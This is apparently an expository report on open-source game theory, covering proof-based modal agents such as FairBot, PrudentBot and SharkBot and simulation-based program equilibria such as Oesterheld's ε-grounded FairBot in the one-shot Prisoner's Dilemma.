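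Other programs can single out DefectBot's text. A program that defects against that exact text and cooperates with everything else passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2, although a defector with any other text would get 3 against it. A FairBot with an added line that makes it cooperate with DefectBot's text fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects. The modified FairBot then finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 2. An opponent that runs other programs can also try to detect when it is being tested.

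The other difference matters even among modal agents. JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. If PrudentBot defected against JustBot but still cooperated with FairBot, JustBot would cooperate and PrudentBot would get 3. Yet JustBot passes PrudentBot's second test, because it defects against DefectBot, which also defects against FairBot. Substituting DefectBot for PrudentBot changes the agent's moves in every match, not just the one against JustBot.

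PrudentBot gets 2 against JustBot, the most any modal agent can get. JustBot cooperates under exactly the same condition as FairBot, so the two are behaviourally equivalent, and a modal agent can't defect against one while cooperating with the other. To get 3, a program has to read its opponent's source text, as in Barasz and colleagues' example of a program that cooperates with that particular FairBot and defects against everything else.

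Rank-0 opponents refer to no third program, so DefectBot's moves against other programs don't affect them. They treat DefectBot as they would any program whose defection PA can prove. But PA can't prove that PrudentBot defects, even when it does, because PrudentBot cooperates with everyone at world 0. CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, therefore defects against DefectBot and cooperates with PrudentBot. PrudentBot can't prove that CUPOD will cooperate, so it defects and gets 3, while DefectBot gets 1.

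### Why there is no best modal agent

No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal, at least among modal agents, and found several obstacles.

Modal agents can punish each other for their moves in other matches. If two modal agents make different moves against some modal opponent, another modal agent exists that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore scores 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot score 1 because they rightly defect against DefectBot. A program that cooperated with DefectBot and defected against TrollBot would score 3 against TrollBot, but it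 would score 0 against DefectBot instead of the 1 it would get by defecting.

Even if we ignore such grudges and judge each match separately, no modal agent can make the right move in every match. The right moves include defecting against JustBot and cooperating with FairBot, and no modal agent can do both.

WaitFairBot is a different kind of obstacle. For a chosen number K, it defects at worlds 0 to K, exactly as DefectBot does. From world K+1 on, it acts like a FairBot that searches in PA+K, so it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every lower world from K upwards. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so from some world onwards. If K is large enough, the agent will already be defecting against WaitFairBot at world K, so WaitFairBot defects forever and each gets 1. An agent that cooperated from world K onwards would have got 2, but every modal agent that defects against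 DefectBot fails to do this for some K, because it examines only finitely many levels of the hierarchy PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on.

A commenter added UnfairBot, which cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against everyone. But it must cooperate at every world, including world 0, to get FairBot to cooperate, and defect at every world to get UnfairBot to cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with everyone at world 0, so it gets a payoff of 1 against UnfairBot, while DefectBot gets 3.

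Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect it to meet. Some of these agents, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore predictions about their opponent, while others, such as FairBot, respond to them sensibly. The researchers do not expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally. They admit that they have no formal version of this argument, and they have not ruled out a useful definition of optimality.

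### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

In the four basic matches, PrudentBot's only advantage over FairBot is the extra point it gets by defecting against CooperateBot. Some people consider it a virtue that FairBot cooperates there, since CooperateBot trusts everyone and has done nothing to deserve a defection. Barasz and colleagues reply that this treats CooperateBot too much like a person.

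Their example is someone with a common cold who would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make her ill enough to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, although it almost certainly won't mutate this way. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and the patient would "cooperate" by going out and spreading it. Nobody thinks she should do that for the virus's sake. LaVictoire makes the same point about rocks: an agent should not make concessions to a rock just because the rock didn't fall on it.

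The argument's proponents accept that it has limits. If a virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate in response, negotiating with it might make sense. And if the patient cared about the virus as much as about her friends, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. So the example justifies defecting when the agent cares only about its own payoff and the opponent would make the same move either way, but it does not justify exploiting a trusting person whose welfare matters to the agent.

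Defecting against CooperateBot may leave even a selfish agent worse off if other programs respond to that defection. One commenter described a family of programs in which level 0 is CooperateBot and each higher level simulates its opponent against the program one level below, then copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the level-1 program defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects in return, so the level-2 program also defects against it, and this mutual defection continues at every higher level.

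| Program | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against each higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A program that defects only against level 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

FairBot scores 1 less than PrudentBot against CooperateBot and 1 more against every imitator, so it does better if imitators outnumber CooperateBots. LaVictoire accepted the example, but was content to defect against the whole family unless he expected imitators to be more common. He thinks that CooperateBots occur naturally, as the virus and the rock do, while somebody has to build an imitator. This reply is weaker in a contest between submitted programs, where somebody builds every entrant.

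Another objection concerns populations in which successful programs multiply and occasionally mutate. Among FairBots, a CooperateBot gets 2 in every match, just as a FairBot does, so nothing stops CooperateBots from spreading by chance. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can exploit them, and the population may end in mutual defection. The commenter who raised the problem argued that PrudentBots may not prevent this, even though a CooperateBot gets 0 from them, because PrudentBots can mutate into FairBots. The two programs earn the same against each other, so nothing selects against the change.

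Selection favours PrudentBot again once CooperateBots appear. If a fraction c of opponents are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots, PrudentBots and DefectBots, PrudentBot's average payoff is c higher than FairBot's. Whether that is enough to keep the DefectBots from spreading depends on how fast each type mutates and multiplies.

A real PrudentBot would also need extra computation for its second proof search. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a version with limited computation exists. (Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof assistant Lean to check results about length-limited programs of this general kind.) If such a version exists, Critch and colleagues suggest studying how it fares in a mixed population when the extra search lowers its payoff. If the search lowers the payoff by s per match, PrudentBot does better than FairBot only while c is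 greater than s. By exploiting CooperateBots, PrudentBots make them rarer, which reduces the benefit of testing for them.

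## Programs that ask what would follow from their own defection

PrudentBot tests how its opponent treats a defector by examining the opponent's match against DefectBot. A more direct test would check, in the current match, whether the opponent would defect if PrudentBot's own defection were provable. Several people tried to write such a test in the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a 9 March 2026 post that builds on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

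A commenter called Joseph found the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked" and proposed a program he named SharkBot, and the post's author proposed another. The commenter who discussed both at greatest length is evidently James Payor, since he recalls how he arrived at the rule for a FairBot that supposes its own cooperation, which *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* credits to Payor. The participants did not work out the results of most matches, and the post's author said he had no time to try his idea on paper. The calculations below are this report's own unless a participant is named.

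### Two suppositions in place of DefectBot

Payor's FairBot follows the rule P ↔ □(□P → Q), where P is "I cooperate" and Q is "my opponent cooperates with me". The post's author added a matching clause about defection:

P ↔ □((□P → Q) and (□¬P → ¬Q))

The program cooperates when PA proves both that its opponent cooperates if the program's cooperation is provable and that its opponent defects if the program's defection is provable. The author pictured this as two simulations of the opponent, one for each supposition. An opponent that cooperates in both is effectively a CooperateBot, and the program should exploit it.

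He worried that supposing a proof of one's own defection might be no different from running the opponent against DefectBot. Payor thought it was different, because the simulated opponent still has the program's full source code, along with a proof of what the program does in this one match. That proof has no bearing on how the program plays against anyone else. This matters for an opponent like JustBot, whose move depends on how the program plays against FairBot.

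### The world where PA proves everything

Against FairBot, Q is equivalent to □P. The cooperation clause becomes □P → □P, which is trivially true. The defection clause becomes □¬P → ¬□P, which means that PA doesn't prove both that the program cooperates and that it defects, or equivalently that PA is consistent. So the rule reduces to P ↔ □(PA is consistent), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The program therefore defects against FairBot. FairBot finds no proof that the program cooperates, so it defects too, and each gets 1.

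The trouble isn't specific to FairBot. For any opponent at all, PA proves each of these lines:

1. If both clauses hold, then □P and □¬P are not both true, because the opponent would have to cooperate and defect at once.
2. P → □¬□⊥, from the program's rule and line 1, because an inconsistent PA would prove both P and ¬P.
3. □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which is Gödel's theorem as PA itself can prove it.
4. □⊥ → P, because an inconsistent PA would also prove both clauses.
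5. P ↔ □⊥, from lines 2 to 4.

On the chain of worlds, every boxed statement is true at world 0, so both suppositions hold there and no opponent can satisfy both clauses. The program cooperates at world 0 and defects against everyone from world 1 on. It scores 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against each of DefectBot, FairBot and a copy of itself, as DefectBot would.

The post describes finding the problem by a different route, through the simple and previously untried exercise of playing its FairBot against DefectBot. Surprisingly, showing that FairBot defects required assuming PA's consistency. For PrudentBot, the assumption had to hold one level further down, inside the simulation in which PrudentBot works out what FairBot would do, and not only in the outer, "real" world. The post calls this apparently fatal.

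Payor had already warned him that one generally can't prove that no proof of any length exists. He regards this as a fault in the translation into provability logic and still thinks the underlying idea is sound. He reads the chain as a kind of "discursive time", a phrase he credits to Sam Eisenstat, in which each box refers to earlier days and everything counts as true on the first day. A program that supposes its own defection therefore has a problem on the first day, because it has also supposed its own cooperation.

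### Assuming consistency inside the box

An obvious repair is to exempt world 0 by assuming PA's consistency where the author needed it:

P ↔ □(¬□⊥ → ((□P → Q) and (□¬P → ¬Q)))

PrudentBot's DefectBot test contains the same condition. At world 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so the formula inside the outer box is true there whatever the opponent does. The table lists the repaired program's move first.

| Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Repaired program's payoff |
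|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | 2 |
| Its own copy | C, C | C, C | C, C | 2 |
| DefectBot | C, D | C, D | D, D | 1 |
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | 2 |

The program now cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it also cooperates with CooperateBot, the one opponent it was supposed to treat differently from FairBot. The defection clause no longer has any effect. Because the program cooperates with everyone at world 0, □¬P (the program provably defects) is false at every later world, which makes "if my defection is provable, you defect" vacuously true there. CooperateBot therefore passes the clause's test of how it responds to defection.

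The remaining formula, □(¬□⊥ → (□P → Q)), defines an ordinary FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. If the opponent defects at some world above world 0, the program has cooperated at every world below the lowest such world. At that world, □P is therefore true and Q is false, so the program defects at every higher world. A FairBot using PA+1 does the same. If the opponent never defects above world 0, both programs always cooperate.

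A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* lists a FairBot using PA+1 among the unexploitable programs that are not equivalent to the original. Because of this difference, the repaired program gets 1 point against PrudentBot, whereas the original FairBot gets 2. The repaired program still cooperates with DefectBot at world 1, so it fails PrudentBot's DefectBot test, and the two programs defect against each other. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for its DefectBot test would cooperate with both the repaired program and the original FairBot.

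Late in the discussion, the post's author wondered whether the suppositions should be about what PA+1, rather than PA, proves about the program. The same problem then appears one world later. PA+1's theorems are as unrestricted at world 1 as PA's are at world 0. So if the rule exempts only world 0, both suppositions hold at world 1, and the program defects against everyone from world 2 on. Exempting world 1 as well restores cooperation with FairBot, but also with CooperateBot.

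### Every rank-0 test has the same limit

A cleverer formula of this kind would not help. The direct tests refer only to the program's own move and its opponent's reply, always inside boxes, so the programs that use them are rank-0 modal agents. By Theorem 4.10 of Barasz and colleagues, any such program that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

A rank-0 program's move at a given world in the chain depends only on the moves that it and its opponent made at lower worlds. Suppose we compare such a program's game against FairBot with its game against CooperateBot.

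At world 0, CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate, and the program makes the same move against each. As long as the program keeps cooperating, FairBot does too, so the program cannot tell the two opponents apart. If it ever defects against CooperateBot, it therefore first defects against FairBot at the same world, and that single defection makes FairBot defect at every later world.

So the program can find out how FairBot responds to its defection only by defecting, and then FairBot won't cooperate with it. PrudentBot avoids this by checking how FairBot responds to DefectBot, because the result of that match doesn't affect what FairBot can prove about PrudentBot. Some source of information outside the match is necessary, even if using a third program looks arbitrary.

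Payor suggested replacing the DefectBot test with a requirement that the opponent defect against at least one program. This removes the arbitrary choice of DefectBot, but the test must then quantify over all programs, which modal formulas can't do. Barasz and colleagues list agents that use quantifiers as an open problem.

The theorem also leaves open whether a direct test could work among copies of itself. A program that defects at world 0 can't get FairBot to cooperate, but with a suitable rule it can cooperate with its copy from world 1 on and still exploit CooperateBot.

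### SharkBot

SharkBot keeps the condition □(□P → Q) from Payor's FairBot and adds a second one. Joseph described it as the possibility that provable defection would lead the opponent to defect. In symbols, SharkBot's rule is:

P ↔ (□(□P → Q) and ◇(□¬P → ¬Q))

On the chain, ◇A ("PA does not disprove A") is true at a world if A is true at some lower world. SharkBot therefore does not need a proof that the opponent would punish a defection. It defects if PA proves that the opponent cooperates while SharkBot provably defects. If PA does not prove this, the second condition holds.

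Joseph was fairly sure that SharkBot would cooperate with itself and FairBot, defect against CooperateBot, and exploit more of the programs that should be exploited than PrudentBot does. On the chain, with no limit on proof length, SharkBot does much worse. The table lists SharkBot's move first.

| Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | SharkBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C | D, C | 3 |
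| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, D | 1 |
| FairBot | D, C | D, D | C, D | 0 |
| Its own copy | D, D | D, D | D, D | 1 |

SharkBot defects at world 0 because there is no lower world to make the diamond true. FairBot therefore defects at world 1 and every world after it. Since SharkBot's defection is provable at world 1 and FairBot defects there, the diamond is true from world 2 on, and SharkBot cooperates. SharkBot does cooperate with FairBot, as Joseph expected, but it gets 0 and FairBot gets 3.

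SharkBot's other condition, "if my cooperation is provable, you cooperate", doesn't prevent this, because it protects a program only if its cooperation really is provable. Payor's FairBot meets that requirement, since whenever it cooperates, PA proves that it does. But SharkBot cooperates only if a certain proof doesn't exist, and PA can't verify that no such proof exists.

Two SharkBots defect against each other because neither can ever prove □P → Q. The formula is false at world 0, where every cooperation is trivially provable but both copies defect. Exempting world 0 from this condition would make the copies cooperate from world 1 on. It would also make SharkBot cooperate with DefectBot, because the condition is never tested again after SharkBot defects at world 0.

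Payor had been considering a similar rule, which he called probably broken. It defects if there is a proof that provable defection would get the opponent to cooperate, and otherwise cooperates if provable cooperation would. He suspected that his condition and Joseph's might be equivalent, and they are, at least as part of these rules. At the first world where SharkBot cooperates, some lower world must satisfy its diamond. SharkBot defects at every world below the first one where it cooperates, so the opponent must defect at that lower world, as Payor's condition requires.

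### Comparing the lengths of proofs

*Yet More Modal Combat* takes another approach to testing the opponent directly, using a program that defects if a weak proof system proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise plays FairBot with a stronger system. This is meant to exploit opponents whose cooperation is obvious and to cooperate with those whose cooperation is harder to prove. The post avoids substituting another program because a real opponent might notice the anomaly and investigate it instead of playing the game.

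A commenter pointed out that if the weak system is PA and the opponent is a FairBot using PA, both defect, because FairBot can't prove that the weak search fails. The post also suggests using the same system for both searches but giving the second a much higher limit on proof length, so that the second search can check every short proof and confirm that the first finds nothing.

Payor's later proposal also uses proof lengths, but sets the limit separately for each match. The program first searches for the shortest proof that its provable cooperation would lead to mutual cooperation. If there is no such proof, it defects. If it finds one, it searches up to a somewhat greater length for a proof that the opponent would cooperate even if the program provably defected. It defects if it finds this second proof and cooperates if it doesn't.

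The extra search is meant to keep the program from cooperating with a CooperateBot just because it found the proof of mutual cooperation first. Limiting the search helps the opponent by fixing how far it must check to establish that the program won't find a reason to defect. Payor said he hadn't properly vetted the idea and that it could easily break.

The program isn't a modal agent, so Theorem 4.10 doesn't apply to it. The theorem relies on swapping provably equivalent statements, but equivalent statements can have proofs of very different lengths. If the shortest proof that CooperateBot cooperates has L characters, both conditionals the program searches for follow from it in one more step, so both have proofs of about L characters. A slightly larger budget is enough to find the second, and the program defects and gets 3. This should work even if CooperateBot's code is complicated, provided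 there is no special shortcut to the proof of mutual cooperation.

Against a FairBot with unlimited proof search, the proof of mutual cooperation is short because it follows from FairBot's code. If PA proves only truths, there is no proof of exploitation within the program's budget. If the program found one, it would defect, and its defection would be provable in PA because its search is finite. The conditional would then imply that FairBot cooperates. But FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the program cooperates, so PA would prove both that the program defects and that it cooperates, and would be inconsistent. The program therefore cooperates, which is also provable in PA, so FairBot cooperates and each gets 2.

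No rank-0 agent can achieve that combination. A FairBot with a limit on proof length may still defect if it can't fit the verification into its search, since checking every possible proof up to the limit takes exponentially many steps.

The proposal has more trouble when the program plays its own copy. "I cooperate" and "my copy cooperates" are then the same statement P, so a proof of mutual cooperation is a proof of □P → P. Löb's argument turns this into a somewhat longer proof of P, and "my copy cooperates even if my defection is provable" follows immediately from P. If the budget covers the extra length, the program finds this proof and defects, although PA has proved that it cooperates. That can't happen if PA proves only truths, so there must be no proof of □P → P, and the two copies defect.

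So the budget has to be large enough to identify a CooperateBot but too small for the indirect argument through Löb's theorem. It is an open question whether any budget meets both conditions and also leads two copies of the program to cooperate.

### Separating the report from the decision

The post eventually abandons modal formulas and proposes starting from an algorithm with two parts, a "quant" and a "manager". The quant searches for proofs about the consequences of every available action and writes a complete report. The manager acts on the report, and its decisions are simple with the usual payoffs.

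| If I cooperate, my opponent will | If I defect, my opponent will | Payoff for C | Payoff for D | Manager's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | defect | 2 | 1 | C |
| cooperate | cooperate | 2 | 3 | D |
| defect | defect | 0 | 1 | D |
| defect | cooperate | 0 | 3 | D |

The manager cooperates only if the opponent will match whatever move it makes. Nobody in the thread disputed this. The difficulty is deciding what the quant should count as a consequence.

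The author imagined the quant searching through all proofs in an unknown random order and handing over the first complete report it finds. Proving what the agent does regardless of the order requires knowing that only one report can turn up. Assuming consistency doesn't guarantee this if the reports use material conditionals about provable moves, though the author thought it would.

Suppose that the opponent is FairBot and that PA proves the agent cooperates. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates, and hence that "if my defection is provable, FairBot cooperates". This is a spurious counterfactual like those in the five-and-ten problem, and a report that includes it leads the manager to defect. The sensible conditional, that FairBot defects if the agent's defection is provable, is also provable if one assumes PA is consistent. Both reports are possible without inconsistency because PA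 has proved that the agent cooperates, while both conditionals are about its defection being provable. In a random search either may come first, so the agent sometimes defects, which contradicts the supposition that PA proves it cooperates. PA therefore does not prove this, and FairBot defects against the agent.

The sensible report follows almost directly from FairBot's code, whereas the spurious one first requires a proof that the agent cooperates. A quant that checked shorter proofs first would therefore probably find the sensible report first against a plain FairBot. But Slepnev's example of a self-fulfilling proof shows that length is unreliable when the environment's code is long, so the search order would need a better justification than proof length.

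The thread also left a more basic disagreement about consequences unresolved. Payor came to think that it may be better for a program to suppose that it cooperates, P, than to suppose that its cooperation is provable, □P. He pictures a program as a set of mechanisms that each fire if doing so would lead to a good outcome. He sees supposing a proof as a shortcut that lets the program skip showing that its opponent can tell what it did.

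The post's author defends supposing that there is a proof of the agent's move, because an opponent in this game can respond only to what it can prove about that move. He extends the point to single-player problems, where he thinks of the environment as containing an implementation of the agent that acts once it proves an action right. The argument fits FairBot very well, but it is a weaker fit for an opponent that runs the agent's code, since such an opponent learns the move without any proof.

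### What to do when the search runs out of time

Any real program will sometimes fail to find a proof that exists. One commenter, who had discussed the matter with Joseph, preferred SharkBot because it still cooperates if it has shown that its opponent reciprocates provable cooperation but runs out of time working out how the opponent responds to defection. It cooperates because it hasn't proved that it could get away with defecting. The post author's program would defect in the same situation, since it hasn't proved that the opponent would punish it.

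The commenter thought the second response dangerous because weaker reasoners would use it most. A program that can't follow its opponent's code would conclude that defection is safe and defect against programs smarter than itself. He compared CooperateBot to a rock, and argued that a program designed to exploit rocks should first make sure it is facing one. Payor agreed that exploitation should rest on positive knowledge and that "definitely defect" is the wrong fallback.

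With the payoffs used here, both mistakes lower the program's payoff by 1. If it cooperates with an opponent that would have cooperated anyway, it gets 2 instead of 3. If it defects against an opponent that would have matched its move, it gets 1 instead of 2. If r is the probability that the opponent cooperates regardless, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r, so cooperating is better when r is below one half. A CooperateBot is usually easy to recognize from its code, so a long search that finds nothing is some evidence that r is low. That supports the commenter's view, unless many of the opponents are CooperateBots with deliberately obscure code.

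The case for defecting by default is that other programs have to verify the default move. If a program cooperates because its search failed, its opponent has to prove that the search fails, which PA can't do when the search has no limit. This is why SharkBot loses to FairBot. With a length limit, the opponent can verify the failure by going through the whole search, but this takes far more computing time than the program it is checking needs. A program that stops searching early and cooperates is easier to verify than one that searches for longer, but it will miss more opponents it could have exploited.

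## Programs that run their opponent instead of proving things about it

A program can learn about its opponent by running the opponent's code and seeing what it does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists simulation as a third family of strategies for these games, after comparing texts, as CliqueBot does, and searching for proofs, as FairBot and its relatives do. Simulation still works when the opponent is something like a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

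The obvious simulator runs its opponent, with itself as the input, and copies the resulting move. If one designer had to publish her program first, this would be enough to get cooperation, because the second designer would see that a cooperating program earns 2 against it and a defecting program earns 1. But if both designers submit this program, the first copy runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever moves. FairBot avoids this regress because Löb's theorem guarantees that there is a finite proof for it to find, whereas the simulator has to wait for its run to finish.

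### Cooperating now and then without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke the loop by adding a little randomness. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, works as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent against this program and copy its move.

When two copies play each other, each run has probability ε of stopping at step 1. The probability that the chain is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε runs. The last run cooperates and every run above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate and each gets 2.

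Against DefectBot, the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and defects otherwise, so DefectBot gets 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average. A cooperator gets 2, so DefectBot does no better than a cooperator if ε is at most one half. (The limit in Oesterheld's work is two thirds, because his payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0.) Defecting occasionally doesn't help either, because an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε) on average, which increases with q if ε is below one half.

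Because of its random step, the grounded FairBot gets only 1 − ε against DefectBot, so it is not strictly unexploitable. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes matches longer. With ε = 0.01, the program loses 0.01 per match against DefectBot and needs 100 runs on average against its copy. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the host called this repeated simulation a little wasteful, since two proof searchers need only as long as it takes to find one proof. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could detect that the runs only copy each other and skip them.

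Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random step plays the role of the first round, as world 0 does for the original FairBot. If the program defected at step 1 instead, two copies would always defect, just as two CUPODs do. His construction can turn any repeated-game strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move into a program for the one-shot game, and the program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

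### A definite response to defection

Suppose a deterministic program cooperates with the grounded FairBot, and ε is 0.1. What would it have got by defecting?

| Reading of the question | What changes | Probability that the opponent cooperates | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal counterfactual | only the program's final move | 1 | 3 |
| Program substitution | DefectBot takes the program's place | 0.1 | 1.2 |
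| Logical counterfactual, as FDT reads it | the program's output wherever anything runs it | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Program substitution gives the same answer as FDT here without supposing anything impossible. It can mislead when the opponent is CliqueBot, which reacts to the substitute's text, or JustBot, which reacts to the substitute's moves in other matches. But the grounded FairBot uses only the move its opponent makes against it, so it treats every program that defects against it the same way. Its response to defection is a fact about its code, and anyone can observe that response by running it against DefectBot.

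To get the causal answer of 3 every time, a program would have to cooperate when the grounded FairBot runs it and defect in the real match. It receives the same input both times, so, as with exact copies, a deterministic program can't do that unless something interferes with one of the runs.

Like the original FairBot, the grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. It responds to its opponent's defection but never checks whether the opponent would respond to its own. Filan wanted a program that could check whether its opponent would cooperate even if the program defected. Oesterheld agreed that this would be desirable but thought it would be difficult. He also gave a reason to hesitate before exploiting CooperateBot. Its designer may have picked it at random from a family that also includes imitators that defect against PrudentBot. A program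 that seems to be playing CooperateBot may then be inside a simulation run by one of those imitators.

A simulator could borrow PrudentBot's test and also run its opponent against DefectBot, but its random step would make it fail its own test some of the time. Suppose a program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise makes both runs, cooperating only if the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. This program nearly always exploits CooperateBot. But its own copy sometimes cooperates with DefectBot at random and so fails the test. The program then defects, and any copy simulating that game defects in turn. If x is the probability that the program cooperates with its copy, then x = ε + (1 − ε)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − ε), barely more than one half.

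Repeating the DefectBot test and going by the majority solves this. With ε = 0.1 and 15 repetitions, the copy fails about 3 times in 100,000, and the two programs cooperate more than 99.9% of the time.

### Simulators and provers cooperate

Two designers who both want robust cooperation may choose different methods, one writing a simulator and the other a proof searcher. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that the two programs still cooperate. Let A be "FairBot cooperates with the grounded FairBot" and B be "the grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random draw". PA proves each of these lines:

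1. □B → A, from FairBot's code.
2. A → B, because the grounded FairBot either cooperates at random or copies FairBot.
3. □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.
5. A, from lines 1 and 4.

Oesterheld models the random draw as a string of bits that the program receives as input, so we can reason about it in PA. The proof then needs only two cases, one for each step of the program.

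The match is even simpler with a variant of FairBot from Critch and colleagues, which cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against the grounded FairBot, that statement is line 2, so we don't need Löb's theorem to show that the variant cooperates.

In the interview, Filan also considered the reverse test, in which a program cooperates if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent defects". The program cooperates with its own copy, because the statement is then trivially true. But Oesterheld pointed out that it also cooperates with DefectBot, and gets 0 because DefectBot always defects. Since the program tests only the response to defection, it cannot distinguish a reciprocator from an unconditional defector. FairBot has a similar problem with unconditional cooperators, which it cannot distinguish from reciprocators.

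The grounded FairBot cooperates at random with probability ε, so it fails PrudentBot's test of whether an opponent provably defects against DefectBot. The original PrudentBot therefore defects against it and gets 1 + 2ε, while the grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot lets an opponent pass if it provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, this version and the grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. The grounded FairBot, FairBot, the variant and the adjusted PrudentBot then all cooperate with one another, and each pair is a program equilibrium if ε is at most one half. CliqueBot defects against all of them.

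### What simulation can sustain

Oesterheld later worked with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer to study which outcomes simulators can sustain in other games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* starts from a problem that arises with three players. Suppose each program stops at random with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others. New runs can then start faster than the random stops end them. The probability h that everything halts satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h², and for ε below one half the relevant solution is ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the programs halt one time in nine.

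The paper solves this by fixing in advance how deep each program's simulations can go. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers, and its "time step" is how many come before the first one below ε. At time step 0, it chooses its move without simulating anything. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, at every earlier time step by giving them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. No chain of simulations can therefore be longer than the original count. The programs also have to store the results they compute, because otherwise their expected running time is infinite for small ε.

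If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, they can sustain nearly all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows. Without shared random numbers they can sustain fewer, because a simulation shows only a sample of what the opponent might do.

A trust game from the paper shows why running the opponent's program once may not be enough. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. If Player 1's program runs Player 2's program once and sends the money if the result is fair, a Player 2 program that is greedy with probability q earns an average of (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This reaches $2.25 at q = 1/4, compared with $2 for always being fair. If Player 1's program instead runs Player 2's program twice, on independent random numbers, and requires a fair result both times, the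 average becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q). This never exceeds $2, so Player 2 no longer gains by being greedy.

In another of the paper's games, punishment works only if two players act together. Three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. If one defects, it gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer. Then everyone gets 9. With shared random numbers, the other two pirates see the same defections and hire lawyers together. Without shared random numbers, each pirate sees a defection only if its own time step is later than the defector's. The others therefore notice too rarely to deter a pirate that defects only at its highest time steps. The paper proves that no simulator in a broad class can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers.

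The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 avoids this problem because each player's move adds a fixed amount to the payoffs, whatever the other does. The paper proves that simulators don't need shared random numbers in such games. They can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets more than 1.

### Testing whether an opponent is nice

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes an attempt to avoid the long chains of simulation. Its author calls a program "nice" if it won't try to exploit an opponent it predicts will cooperate. A program that cooperates with nice opponents and defects against all others should itself be nice, so such programs should recognize and cooperate with one another. However, they need a test for niceness, which is difficult to find.

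In the first test, an agent runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. The grounded FairBot passes after two nested calls. But an exploiter can detect the test by running its own opponent on an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, while a program that tries to run its opponent crashes. The exploiter cooperates in the first case and defects in the second, so it passes the test, then defects in the real match and gets 3 while the tester gets 0.

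According to the post, an opponent can detect any test against a naive program, one whose move doesn't depend on whom it is playing. Disguising CooperateBot's code wouldn't help, because the exploiter observes its behavior. The grounded FairBot nearly always avoids this problem because it runs the exploiter against FairBot itself, not a stand-in, and so detects the defection.

The DefectBot test has the same weakness. An opponent can single out DefectBot by its behaviour as well as its text, so a simulating PrudentBot may cooperate with a program it could have exploited.

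The post's second test replaces the opponent's calls to the tester with the answer C, and the tester then checks whether the edited program can still defect. The grounded FairBot passes because both of its steps now lead to cooperation. But one exploiter cooperates only if the tester would cooperate with DefectBot. If the edit also replaces that call with C, the exploiter passes the test even though it defects in the real match. The post therefore replaces only calls in which the opponent runs the tester against the opponent itself, and the test would also need a rule against hiding such calls behind other names.

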